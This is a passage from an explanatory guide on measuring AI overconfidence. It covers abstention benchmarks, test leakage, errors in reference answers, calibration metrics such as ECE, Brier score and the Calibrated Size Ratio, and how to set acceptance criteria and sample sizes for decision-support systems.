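For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions based on Arctic research papers and gave each to eight current models in two forms. One form offered the right answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one. Each model answered each form three times.

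ChatGPT Astra declined about 74% of the questions with no right answer, but it also declined 63.0% of those with a right answer, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of good judgment. Claude models declined 36.1% to 48.5% of the answerable questions, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra declined none of them. Removing the right answer raised the rate of declining by an average of only 5 points, and for six of the eight models the change was too small to rule out chance.

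These are specialist questions, so declining an answerable one is reasonable when a model lacks the knowledge to answer it. A model also can't detect that the right answer is missing if it couldn't have identified that answer in the first place. The tester should therefore also look separately at the questions the system gets right when the correct option is present. If it picks a wrong option on those questions after the correct one is removed, a lack of subject knowledge is unlikely to explain the error.

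### Matching the way the live system asks

Adding answer options to a question can change a model's calibration, even when one option is right. Chhikara gave nine models the same factual questions with and without options. The options were the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini.

| Model and question set | Right, no options | Right, with options | Gap, no options | Gap, with options |
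|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (hard) | 35.1% | 73.4% | 45.0 points | 3.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 75.0 points | 32.0 points |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA (easy) | 89.7% | 95.6% | 7.1 points | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4-turbo, TriviaQA | 90.4% | 95.4% | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |

On SimpleQA, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by about as much as accuracy rose, so most of the improvement probably came from easier questions rather than lower confidence. Answer options make questions easier because a random guess among four is right 25% of the time, and a model may recognise a name it couldn't recall. On TriviaQA, the two larger models became more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated their confidence on questions that were already easy.

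Models also declined to answer less often when given options to choose from. Gemma2-9B declined 33.3% of the SimpleQA questions without options but only 1.8% with them. If users will type open questions, a multiple-choice test could miss most of the overconfidence they will encounter and understate how often the model declines.

How often a model declines to answer also depends on how the system offers that option. *Knowing When to Abstain* found that adding an explicit option to decline had much more effect on medical questions than altering the questions themselves. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), GPT-5 correctly declined 4.9% of the unanswerable questions in one image-based set, and 37.2% when given a very strong instruction to decline when necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 1.2% to 41.5%. The test should therefore include such an instruction only if the live prompt does.

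### New sites, later periods and rare groups

A system may be well calibrated at one hospital and overconfident at another with different scanners or patients. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this problem with image classifiers trained on clean pictures and tested on pictures with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other distortion. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and calibration generally got worse, whichever method the researchers used to estimate uncertainty.

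GPT-5, a much newer kind of model, failed similarly in the clinical study. On the ordinary questions, it was underconfident by 1.9 points. When the questions no longer included the correct option, its accuracy fell by almost 64 points but its confidence fell by only 12, so it became overconfident by about 50 points. Because the study changed the questions rather than the patients, its results can't predict how much calibration would worsen at another hospital. But they do show that a model that is well calibrated on familiar cases can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

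To test a new site or period, the tester should draw a random sample from it, as in the main test. If confidence and accuracy were both 90% at the old site but are 88% and 80% at the new one, confidence has fallen much less than accuracy, and the system is now overconfident by 8 points. Deliberately distorted inputs are easier to obtain and can reveal weaknesses early, but they may not resemble the inputs from a new site.

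Calibration can also vary by type of case within one site. On Chhikara's open SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's average gap was 35 points for questions about places and 53 for questions about numbers. The tester should choose the groups before seeing the results, because with enough groups, some will look overconfident by chance.

### Errors in the reference answers

A reference answer can be wrong because an expert made a mistake, a clerk copied the wrong line, or the facts changed. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong and the system errs on 1% of cases. If the errors are independent, they will rarely fall on the same case, so the system will appear to err on about 4%.

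Errors in the reference answers matter most when the system is very accurate. Suppose it gives 400 answers with 98% confidence and makes 4 errors, but the reference answers are wrong for 12 of the cases it got right. The test will count 16 errors, so the system will appear 96% accurate and overconfident by 2 percentage points, when it is actually 99% accurate and underconfident by 1 point.

Automated grading adds its own errors. The language model that graded responses in AbstentionBench agreed with human judgments on 88% of a sample. That may be good enough to compare models that differ widely, but not to tell whether a system's error rate is 2% or 4%.

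A tester can correct for such errors by re-examining some of the cases:

1. Take every apparent confident error and a random sample of apparent successes from the high-confidence band.
2. Mix them together and remove both the system's answers and the reference answers.
3. Have two experts answer each case independently from the original material, with a third expert to settle disagreements.
4. Compare the experts' answers with the system's, and set aside any case that has no clear answer.
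5. Add the confirmed errors to the estimated number of errors among all the apparent successes.

Suppose the reviewers find that 12 of the 16 apparent errors were mistakes in the reference answers, which leaves 4 real errors. If the tester stopped there, the system would appear 99% accurate. But the reviewers also check 96 of the 384 apparent successes, a quarter of them, and find one in which the system and the reference answer were both wrong. The best estimate is therefore 4 such errors among all the successes and 8 errors in total. The system's estimated accuracy is 98%, which matches its confidence.

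Reviewing only the apparent errors can lower the error count but never raise it, so it always favours the system. Reviewing a sample of the apparent successes corrects this bias. However, one error in 96 gives only a rough estimate, and the true number among the 384 could plausibly be from 1 to about 20. The tester should review more cases if the result is close to an acceptance criterion.

A reference answer is especially likely to share the AI's errors when the people who recorded it had already seen the AI's suggestion, or when another language model produced it. In the earlier invoice example, a hurried clerk might choose the same bold but incorrect total as the system. Wilcox and colleagues used language models to write and check their Arctic questions, and acknowledge that automated checking can preserve such errors.

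### Test items the system has already seen

If the test questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answers. Its accuracy will then be higher on the test than in real work, and the test may understate its overconfidence.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cases in the running example had leaked into training, and that the system gets all 200 right with 95% confidence. If its accuracy and confidence on the other 800 match the original averages, overall accuracy will be 81.2% and average confidence 86.6%. Measured overconfidence will be 5.4 points, but it will still be 8 points on new cases.

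Public question sets carry the greatest risk of leakage. MedMCQA, SimpleQA and TriviaQA have been on the internet for years, and some models in LifeEval appeared to have memorized the official life tables. Leakage can also spoil an unanswerable question. If a tester deletes a number from a famous maths problem, a model that has memorized the original may supply the missing number, which would look like a fabrication.

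The best protection against leakage is to use private cases that arose after the model's training ended. Accuracy will usually be higher on cases the model has seen, so comparing the new cases with older ones can reveal leakage. However, the newer cases may be harder. Testers can help separate the two explanations by rewording the older cases, or by changing their numbers and working out the new answers.

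The case file can also contain the answer. A patient's record may include a discharge letter with the final diagnosis, which nobody knew at the time the nurse would have used the system. The tester should remove everything added after the decision was made. If the system can search the web, the tester should also check whether it found the test answers there.

A private set stops being a fair test once the developer uses it to improve the system. Even if no one trains the model on it, a developer who keeps adjusting a prompt until the results improve is fitting the prompt to those cases. The tester should therefore give the developer a separate set for this work and keep the final test cases hidden.

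## Measuring overconfidence from the results

After a test, the tester knows how confident the system was in each answer and whether the answer was right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) identifies 82 major measures for summarising these results. They assess different things, and some barely change when a system makes six times as many confident errors as its confidence implies.

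### The reliability table

A reliability table groups answers into bands of similar confidence, which papers call bins, and compares each band's mean confidence with its accuracy. The tester should choose the bands before seeing the results and put one boundary at the live system's cut-off. In the running example that boundary is 95%, so the top band contains exactly the answers the office acts on without checking.

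| Confidence band | Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Errors implied | Errors made | Made ÷ implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 150 | 58% | 56% | +2 | 63 | 66 | 1.0 |
| 65–80% | 200 | 73% | 67% | +6 | 54 | 66 | 1.2 |
| 80–95% | 250 | 88% | 78% | +10 | 30 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 95–100% | 400 | 98% | 88% | +10 | 8 | 48 | 6.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 84.5% | 76.5% | +8 | 155 | 235 | 1.5 |

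The top two bands have the same gap of 10 points. At 88% confidence, a user expects 12 errors in 100 and gets 22, nearly twice as many. At 98%, however, the user expects 2 and gets 12, six times as many.

Lane advises using the mean confidence of the answers in a band instead of the band's midpoint, because the answers may cluster at one end. The midpoint of the top band is 97.5%, which would imply 10 errors instead of 8. If a language model states only a few round percentages, each common percentage can have its own band.

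A reliability diagram plots the same results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram can mislead when a confidence band contains few cases, so the tester should show the case counts beside it. Cases the AI declined to answer can't be marked right or wrong, so the tester should list them in a separate row.

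### Average overconfidence and the high-confidence band

The bottom row of the table gives the system's overall overconfidence, 84.5% − 76.5% = 8 percentage points. This figure does not depend on the choice of bands.

The weakness of this measure is that opposite gaps cancel. A second hypothetical system, the mixed system, has the same confidence figures and the same 88% accuracy in the top band, but accuracies of 60%, 79% and 98% in the lower three. It is underconfident in those three bands and overconfident by 10 points in the top one. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 84.5%, so its overall overconfidence is 0, yet the office would still act on 48 wrong answers.

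The tester therefore needs the error rate in the high-confidence band as well. In both systems it is 12%, while the confidence implies 2%. This error rate is the most direct measure of the harm overconfidence can do, because nobody checks these answers.

In *What Is Your Metric Telling You?*, Kirchenbauer, Oaks and Heim (2022) argue for measuring calibration on the outputs that trigger an action. In one of their examples, a disease classifier alerts a doctor, and a tester might judge it only on outputs with a confidence above 0.95. They also tested common methods of improving calibration on image classifiers and found that many that improved the usual overall measure did not consistently improve measures designed for particular uses. A good overall figure is therefore not a safe substitute for measuring calibration on the outputs that trigger the action.

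### Expected calibration error

The usual overall measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the size of the gap in each band, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

For the running example, this gives 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.080. ECE measures how far confidence is from accuracy on average, in either direction. It equals the overconfidence of 8 points here only because every band is overconfident.

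The mixed system also has an ECE of 0.080, although three of its four bands are underconfident. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues mention a signed version of ECE, which keeps the plus or minus sign of each band's gap. But when the bands are weighted by their number of cases, the signed gaps add up to average confidence minus accuracy, so overconfident and underconfident bands can cancel out, just as they can in the overall figure.

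ECE also depends on how the tester chooses the bands. If the mixed system's top two bands were merged, the new band would have 94.2% mean confidence and 91.8% accuracy, and ECE would fall from 0.080 to 0.030. With a single band for all cases, ECE would be 0. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, warn that this choice lets an analyst "fudge results", deliberately or not, which is a particular concern when a regulator wants one standard for everyone.

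Narrower bands don't fully solve the problem, because ECE is biased upward in small samples. Even in a perfectly calibrated system, each band's accuracy would be a little above or below its confidence by chance, and ECE counts both as error. A calibrated system with the same cases and confidence figures as the running example would have an average ECE of about 0.016. With only 100 cases in the same proportions, the average would be about 0.05, so an ECE of 0.05 in a test that small would not be evidence of miscalibration.

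Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the bias can persist even in very large tests. If the bands keep getting narrower and the number of cases in each stays limited, the average error of a perfectly calibrated system never falls to zero, which they call a "noise floor". Their version of ECE weights bands by width instead of by number of cases, but chance gaps also inflate the usual version.

Finally, Sumler and colleagues point out that ECE averages within each band, so a few wildly wrong predictions may hardly affect the result. In a test of 1,000 cases, one wrong answer given at 99.9999% confidence can change ECE by at most about 0.001, and a wrong answer given at 96% has almost the same effect.

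### Correcting ECE and testing for miscalibration

A tester can reduce the upward bias by estimating how much of the measured gap is due to luck and subtracting it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) introduced a correction of this kind. For each band, the tester draws many random accuracies from a normal distribution centred on the measured accuracy a, with variance a(1 − a)/n, where n is the number of cases in the band. The average gap for these random accuracies is larger than the measured gap, and the difference is an estimate of the bias.

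In the running example, this correction lowers ECE from 0.080 to about 0.077. Nearly all of the change comes from the lowest band, where a gap of 2 points in 150 cases could easily be due to chance. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with a faster direct calculation.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* describes its correction for ordinary ECE as a heuristic and notes that uncorrected ECE may overstate the error by different amounts for different models. Ranking two models by uncorrected ECE may therefore put them in the wrong order.

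The correction is better justified when the measure uses squared gaps. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) subtracts from each band's squared gap the average amount that chance alone would produce in a calibrated system. In the running example, this lowers the average squared gap from 0.0073 to 0.0065. If the same percentages came from only 100 cases, the correction would be 0.0077, and the corrected result would be slightly below zero.

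The simple overconfidence figure, which is a signed average, does better in that small test. With 100 cases, an overconfidence of 8 points is still about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, because gaps in the same direction add up while random ones tend to cancel. That is a good reason to start with the signed average when testing specifically for overconfidence.

#### How T-Cal tests for miscalibration

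T-Cal also tests whether the corrected error is larger than chance can explain:

1. Divide the confidence scale into 2 bands, then 4, then 8, and so on, and calculate the corrected squared error each time.
2. Simulate a calibrated system by keeping the confidence figures and randomly marking each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence.
3. Repeat the simulation many times to find how large the corrected error gets by chance at each number of bands.
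4. Report miscalibration if the real error is above the chance limit for any number of bands, with stricter limits to allow for the repeated tests.

A test that uses several numbers of bands avoids having to pick one, and can find both broad and narrow faults. Lee and colleagues tested image classifiers with T-Cal and with binomial tests, which compare the number of right answers in a group with the number its confidence implies. One classifier failed with an ECE of only 0.62% while another passed with 1.13%, so ranking them by ECE alone would have favoured the one that failed.

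Lee and colleagues stress that passing the test doesn't prove that a system is calibrated, because the test may have had too few cases to detect the fault. Lane points out that failing a very large test can also mean little, because no real system is perfectly calibrated and enough data will reveal even a trivial gap. The test can provide evidence of miscalibration, but it doesn't show whether the fault is overconfidence or how much it matters.

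T-Cal is designed for confidence figures that vary continuously. If a language model states a few round percentages, a tester can run a binomial test on each one. The test also works for a whole band if its confidence figures are close together. In the top band of the running example, a calibrated system would make 8 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so 48 errors are about 14 standard deviations above the average. In the lowest band, 66 errors are half a standard deviation above the expected 63.

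*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a range for the squared-gap measure rather than a pass-or-fail result, and its estimate is less biased than T-Cal's.

#### Measures without bands

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues propose measuring calibration without bands. The tester sorts the answers from least to most confident and keeps a running total of confidence minus correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Dividing each total by the number of cases gives a curve that stays close to zero for a calibrated system. One of their two measures, ECCE-R, is the distance between the curve's highest and lowest points.

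This distance is the largest surplus or shortfall of errors in any continuous range of confidence, as a share of all cases. It is about 0.080 in the running example and about 0.040 in the mixed system, where the top band contains 40 more errors per 1,000 cases than its confidence implies. A calibrated system with similar confidence figures would average about 0.017 in a test of this size. The measure detects the fault that cancelled out in the mixed system's average, but it is harder to explain to a manager than "12% instead of 2%".

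### The Brier score

The Brier score, which rewards honest forecasts, is still one of the most common measures. For answers that are either right or wrong, the modern version is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It ranges from 0 to 1 (Brier's original ranged from 0 to 2), and lower is better. An answer given at 98% confidence has a squared error of 0.0004 if it is right and 0.9604 if it is wrong.

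If every answer has the mean confidence of its band, the running example scores 0.1736. If the developer then recalibrates the system perfectly by replacing each band's confidence with its accuracy, the score falls only to 0.1663, an improvement of about 4%. In the office's accounts, the same change cut the total cost from 7,800 to 5,000.

The score barely registers the fault because it combines calibration with other properties. It splits into three terms:

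Brier score = calibration − discrimination + uncertainty

- The calibration term averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. It is 0.0073 here, and 0 for a calibrated system.
- The discrimination term, which papers call resolution, averages the squared differences between each band's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is 0.0135.
- The uncertainty term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), or 0.765 × 0.235 = 0.1798.

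The three terms give a score of 0.0073 − 0.0135 + 0.1798 = 0.1736. Most of the score comes from the 23.5% error rate. A 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy becomes only 0.01 when squared. Recalibration removes the first term and leaves the others unchanged.

So a more overconfident system can have a better Brier score. A system that was 99% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time would be overconfident by 9 points, one more than the running example, but its score would be only 0.098. The Brier score measures how good the probabilities are overall, so it can help a buyer choose between systems, but a low score doesn't mean that confident answers are safe.

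The Brier score is much more informative when compared with the score expected if the confidence were justified. In the running example, that expected score is the average of confidence × (1 − confidence), which is 0.110, while the actual score is 0.174. The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test in 1986 for whether such a difference could be due to chance, and here the difference is about 11 standard deviations. Lane reports that in one comparison this test was less sensitive than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares the expected and actual numbers of errors in each confidence band.

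Another common measure, the logarithmic score, penalises extremely confident wrong answers more heavily. It averages −ln(probability given to what happened), so a wrong answer scores 0.9 at 60% confidence and 3.9 at 98%. Perfect recalibration would lower the running example's score by about 11%, from 0.568 to 0.508. But one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the score infinite. Lane warns that a single mislabelled reference answer may therefore have a large effect on the result.

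### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that a gap should be judged against the error rate that the confidence implies. A gap of 5 points matters little at 55% confidence, where users expect 45 errors in 100, but at 95% it doubles the expected number. Their measure, the Calibrated Size Ratio, gives each wrong answer a weight of 1/(1 − confidence), adds up the weights and divides by the total number of cases N:

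CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1/(1 − confidence), summed over the wrong answers

Each wrong answer given with confidence c has a weight of 1/(1 − c), so an error at 60% confidence has a weight of 2.5 and one at 98% has a weight of 50. Right answers have a weight of zero. In a calibrated system, a share 1 − c of the answers with confidence c are wrong, so the total weight divided by the number of answers should be about 1. A ratio above 1 indicates overconfidence.

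Using the mean confidence of each band, the running example gives

(66/0.42 + 66/0.27 + 55/0.12 + 48/0.02) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 3.3.

This ratio is the average of the "made ÷ implied" column in the reliability table, weighted by the number of cases. The top band contributes almost three quarters of the total but only half of ECE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret the ratio as a sample size, so a value of 3.3 means a calibrated system would need a test about 3.3 times as large to make this many errors at the same confidence levels.

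#### Why a tiny ECE gives no protection

Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that, with N cases, ECE can be below 1/N while the ratio is arbitrarily large. They set aside one wrong answer and give the others confidence figures that match the accuracy in every band, so that ECE is 0. Then they put the wrong answer back with a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is tiny. This adds less than 1/N to ECE but 1/(Nδ) to the ratio, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. With 1,000 cases and a δ of one in a million, ECE is below 0.001 and the ratio is above 1,000.

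The paper also shows that this can happen in practice. The researchers tested a decision-tree program on 15 datasets, with and without two methods of rescaling its confidence. Before rescaling, the ratio was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets. After isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps to past results, it was that high on ten. Isotonic regression assigns 100% or 0% to a top or bottom step if all the past cases there had the same outcome, and some new cases then turn out differently. After Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, the ratio was not that high on any dataset.

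#### Weaknesses of the ratio

The ratio is undefined if any answer has 100% confidence, which is a serious problem when testing language models. A tester could replace every 100% with a slightly lower figure, but the result would depend on the figure chosen. At the rates that Dai and Wang found for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 answers would include about 144 errors given at 100% confidence. These errors would add about 144 to the ratio if the tester replaced 100% with 99.9%, and about 1,440 if the tester used 99.99%. Both results show severe overconfidence, but the size of the ratio tells us little about how severe it is.

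A single case can also dominate the result. One error at 99.99% confidence adds 10 to the ratio in a test of 1,000 cases, three times as much as all 235 errors in the running example combined. If the reference answer for that case were wrong, the ratio would make the system look badly overconfident when its answer was right. In the 15-dataset study, the average ratio after isotonic regression was about 326,000, which can only reflect a few enormous values.

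The ratio can also hide overconfidence, because it is an average. Suppose a system gives half its answers 98% confidence and gets 4% of them wrong, twice the implied rate. If it gives the other half 50% confidence and gets them all right, the two halves have ratios of 2 and 0, which average to an overall ratio of 1.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues also turn the ratio into a "risk probability". They calculate how many standard deviations the ratio is above 1, which is about 15 in the running example, and look up the share of a normal distribution below that point. The result is one minus a p-value, although they describe it as the probability that the confidence figures are risky. A p-value is the chance that a calibrated system would produce a ratio at least this high. The probability that a system is overconfident also depends on how common overconfidence is among similar systems.

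Suppose a buyer tests 100 systems, of which 90 are calibrated and 10 are badly overconfident. About 4 or 5 of the calibrated ones would get a risk probability above 95% by chance, along with all 10 overconfident ones. Nearly a third of the systems above 95% would therefore be calibrated.

Like any p-value, the risk probability also depends on the number of test cases. A system with 98% confidence and 97.5% accuracy has a ratio of 1.25. Its risk probability would be about 87% with 1,000 cases and over 99.9% with 10,000, although it is overconfident by only half a percentage point in both tests. A large risk probability is therefore a reason to inspect the confident errors, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

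Sumler and colleagues propose a gentler way of giving more weight to confident errors. Their Entropic Calibration Difference multiplies each difference between confidence and outcome by ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is the confidence. This weight is 0.3 at 58% confidence and 3.9 at 98%. The result is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. In the running example, it is about +0.22. The number has no natural scale, so they recommend using it in a statistical test. The measure is also undefined at 100% confidence.

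### Measuring discrimination

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the standard measure of whether users can rely on confidence to find the errors. None of the calibration measures shows this. To draw the curve, the tester lowers the confidence cut-off step by step and plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. In the running example, the tester accepts 46% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones at a cut-off of 95%.

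The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is the same discrimination figure used earlier to compare methods. In the running example, the AUC is about 0.68 when answers in the same band count as ties.

AUC depends only on the order of the answers, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as Martin-Maroto and colleagues show. If the developer recalibrated the running example band by band, the overconfidence would disappear but the AUC would still be 0.68. AUC therefore can't detect overconfidence, and the developer can't use such rescaling to improve poor discrimination.

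#### Error rate against coverage

AUC summarises all cut-offs in one number, but an office has to choose a single cut-off. A curve of error rate against coverage helps with this choice. For each cut-off, coverage is the share of cases at or above it, and the error rate is the share of those cases with wrong answers.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Error rate implied | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
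| 95% | 40% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| 80% | 65% | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| 65% | 85% | 10.8% | 19.9% |
| None | 100% | 15.5% | 23.5% |

The office needs an error rate below 5% to justify skipping checks, and all of these cut-offs give error rates well above that. A stricter cut-off, such as 99%, might work, but the tester would have to split the top band to find out. If the system declines some cases, the tester should still measure coverage as a share of all cases, so that the system can't look better by declining the hard ones.

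#### Calibrated but uninformative, overconfident but useful

Two invented systems show how far calibration and discrimination can differ. Each gets 765 of 1,000 cases right. The flat system gives 76.5% confidence to every answer. The sorting system gives 99% confidence to 750 answers, of which 735 are right, and 90% confidence to the other 250, of which only 30 are right.

| Measure | Flat system | Sorting system |
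|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 20 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Answers at 95% or above | None | 750, of which 2% are wrong |

The flat system's confidence doesn't help identify its 235 errors, whereas the sorting system puts 220 of its 235 errors in one small group. Under the office's 95% rule, the sorting system would require much less checking, because the office would check only that group and act on the other 750 answers, of which only 15 are wrong.

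The system would still be dangerous under a different rule. An office that acted on every answer with a stated confidence of 90% or above would accept all 235 errors. Recalibration would remove this danger and lower the Brier score to 0.041, because the system already gives lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Rescaling could not do the same for the flat system.

### Which measures to report

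Four measures cover the questions that matter most in decision support:

| Measure | Result in the running example | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability table with case counts | Gaps of 2, 6, 10 and 10 points | Shows at which confidence levels the fault lies |
| Overconfidence, overall and for each group of cases | 8 points overall | Gives the direction of the fault and needs no bands |
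| Error rate in the high-confidence band, beside the implied rate | 12%, against 2% | Measures the errors that nobody would check |
| Error rate against coverage | 12% at 40% coverage, 23.5% at 100% | Shows whether a different cut-off would be safe and how many cases it would leave to check |

ECE is worth adding when readers want to compare the results with published ones, as long as the tester states the bands and any correction. AUC and the Brier score are useful for comparing versions of a system on the same cases. The Calibrated Size Ratio can warn of extreme errors if no answer has 100% confidence, but the tester should then read the cases that triggered the warning, starting with their reference answers.

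## Setting the acceptance criteria and the sample size

Test results show how overconfident a system is, but someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to use. The tester and the office should agree on the acceptance criteria before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they can too easily justify accepting a 6% error rate when they would have set the limit at 5%.

### Deriving the main limit from costs

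In the running example, a check costs r = 5 and an unchecked error costs L = 100, so skipping a check lowers the expected cost only if the answer is more than 95% likely to be right. The error rate for the high-confidence band as a whole must therefore be below r/L = 5/100 = 5%. At exactly 5%, 400 unchecked answers would contain 20 errors, which would cost 2,000, the same as checking all 400.

The limit is stricter when errors do more harm. An office that is unsure how much harm an error does should use the highest plausible estimate, because a limit that is too loose lets through the errors the office most wants to avoid.

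This criterion allows some overconfidence, as long as accuracy in the band stays above 95%. The office needs a separate limit on overconfidence if staff also see the percentages or if it expects to change its cut-off.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) argues that in many applications it is hard to estimate how bad an error is compared with a check, and gives the example of an autopilot that has to decide when to disengage. With the paper's method, the user sets an acceptable error rate instead. But choosing an error rate still implies a judgment about how bad errors are, because a limit of 1% makes sense only if an error is about 100 times as bad as a check. Working out this ratio is a good way to examine a limit that someone has chosen by instinct.

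A band can also meet the limit on average while part of it fails. Suppose 200 answers with confidence of 98% or more contain 1 error, and 200 answers with confidence from 95% to just under 98% contain 16. The error rate for all 400 is 4.25%, so the band meets the limit. But the 16 errors in the lower half cost 1,600, and checking those 200 answers would have cost 1,000. The tester should therefore look at the lower part of the band separately.

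### Showing that the error rate is below the limit

A measured error rate below 5% isn't enough to accept a system, because a small test can go well by luck. A system with a true error rate of 6% would get through 20 cases without an error 29% of the time.

The tester can allow for luck by calculating an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results. If a system makes k errors in n cases, the exact binomial 95% upper bound is the value of b that solves

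Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. If the true error rate were higher than b, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. The system passes if b is below 5%.

When there are no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives a b of 5.03% for 58 cases and 4.95% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of cases that can demonstrate an error rate below 5%.

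The 95% confidence level means that a system with a true error rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a passing system's true error rate is below 5% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what proportion of the systems the office tests are bad.

In the running example, the system made 48 errors in 400 high-confidence cases, an error rate of 12%, with an upper bound of about 15%. The tester can calculate a lower bound in the same way, by finding the error rate at which 48 or more errors would happen only 5% of the time. This lower bound is about 9%, well above the 5% limit, so the system has failed, and testing more cases wouldn't change that. To pass with 400 high-confidence cases, it could have made at most 12 errors.

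Some results are inconclusive. If a system made 9 errors in 208 cases, its measured error rate would be 4.3%, with a lower bound of about 2% and an upper bound of about 7%. The office wouldn't know whether skipping the checks would save money, so it should keep checking. The test report should distinguish this result from a clear failure, because the developer of a system that might be good enough may want to pay for a larger test.

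### How many cases the test needs

The table shows five plans that can each demonstrate an error rate below 5%. The third column assumes that 40% of cases fall in the high-confidence band, as in the running example. The last two columns show how often a good system would pass.

| Cases in the band | Errors allowed | Cases needed in all | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 2% |
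|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 148 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 233 | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 310 | 87% | 55% |
| 208 | 5 | 520 | 98% | 76% |
| 336 | 10 | 840 | over 99% | 92% |

Under each of the five plans, a bad system has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the plans differ in how often they reject a good one. A system with a 2% error rate would save the office 1,200 for every 1,000 cases, but the 59-case plan would reject it 70% of the time. The 208-case plan would reject it 24% of the time.

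The larger plan is usually worth the money. This criterion requires reference answers only for cases in the band, so moving from 59 to 208 requires 149 more. Even if each reference answer costs 15, three times as much as a check, the extra ones cost 2,235 in total. An office that handles 1,000 cases a month would lose 2,400 in two months if it wrongly rejected a system that saved 1,200 a month.

A random sample of 520 cases will contain 208 high-confidence cases on average, but about half the time it will contain fewer. The tester can avoid this by drawing cases in random order and stopping when the 208th high-confidence case appears. The stopping point then depends on the confidence figures and not on the errors, so this method doesn't favour the system, whereas stopping as soon as the error rate looked good would.

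Stricter limits require many more cases. If no errors are allowed, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 0.5% requires 598 cases in the band, or about 1,500 in all, and a single error would mean failure. When errors are extremely expensive, an office may be unable to collect enough cases to justify skipping the checks, however good the system is.

### Why "no significant miscalibration" is not a pass

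A supplier may report that a statistical test found no significant difference between its system's confidence and its accuracy. That result alone does not show that the system is well calibrated, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

Suppose a supplier tests the system in the running example on 50 cases, 20 of which fall in the high-confidence band. If the system's 98% confidence were accurate, those 20 answers would contain 0.4 errors on average. A binomial test at the usual 5% level would show significant miscalibration only if there were 3 or more. The system's true error rate in the band is 12%, six times the 2% implied by its confidence, but it would still make 2 errors or fewer 56% of the time. In those cases, the supplier could truthfully say that it had found no significant miscalibration.

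A significance test assumes that the system is calibrated until the data show otherwise, so a supplier can improve its chances of passing by testing fewer cases. Requiring the upper bound on the error rate to be below the limit prevents this, because the supplier must test enough cases to show that the error rate is low enough. Even with no errors, 20 cases give an upper bound of 13.9%, which is far above the limit.

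The significance test can also reject a system that the office should accept. Suppose a very large test includes 4,000 answers with 98% confidence, of which 120 are wrong. That confidence implies 80 errors, and the difference is 4.5 standard deviations, so the miscalibration is highly significant. But the error rate is 3%, with an upper bound of 3.5%, and the office would still save money by skipping the checks.

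### Minimum coverage

A system could meet the main criterion by giving high confidence to very few cases. If it put only one case in a hundred in the high-confidence band and got nearly all of those right, it would pass a large enough test but save the office almost no work. The criteria therefore also need a minimum coverage, the share of all cases that must fall in the band.

Costs can also set this limit. If the error rate in the band is 2%, each unchecked answer saves 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3 on average. If running the system costs the office 900 for every 1,000 cases, the office needs at least 300 unchecked answers to break even, so the minimum coverage is 30%.

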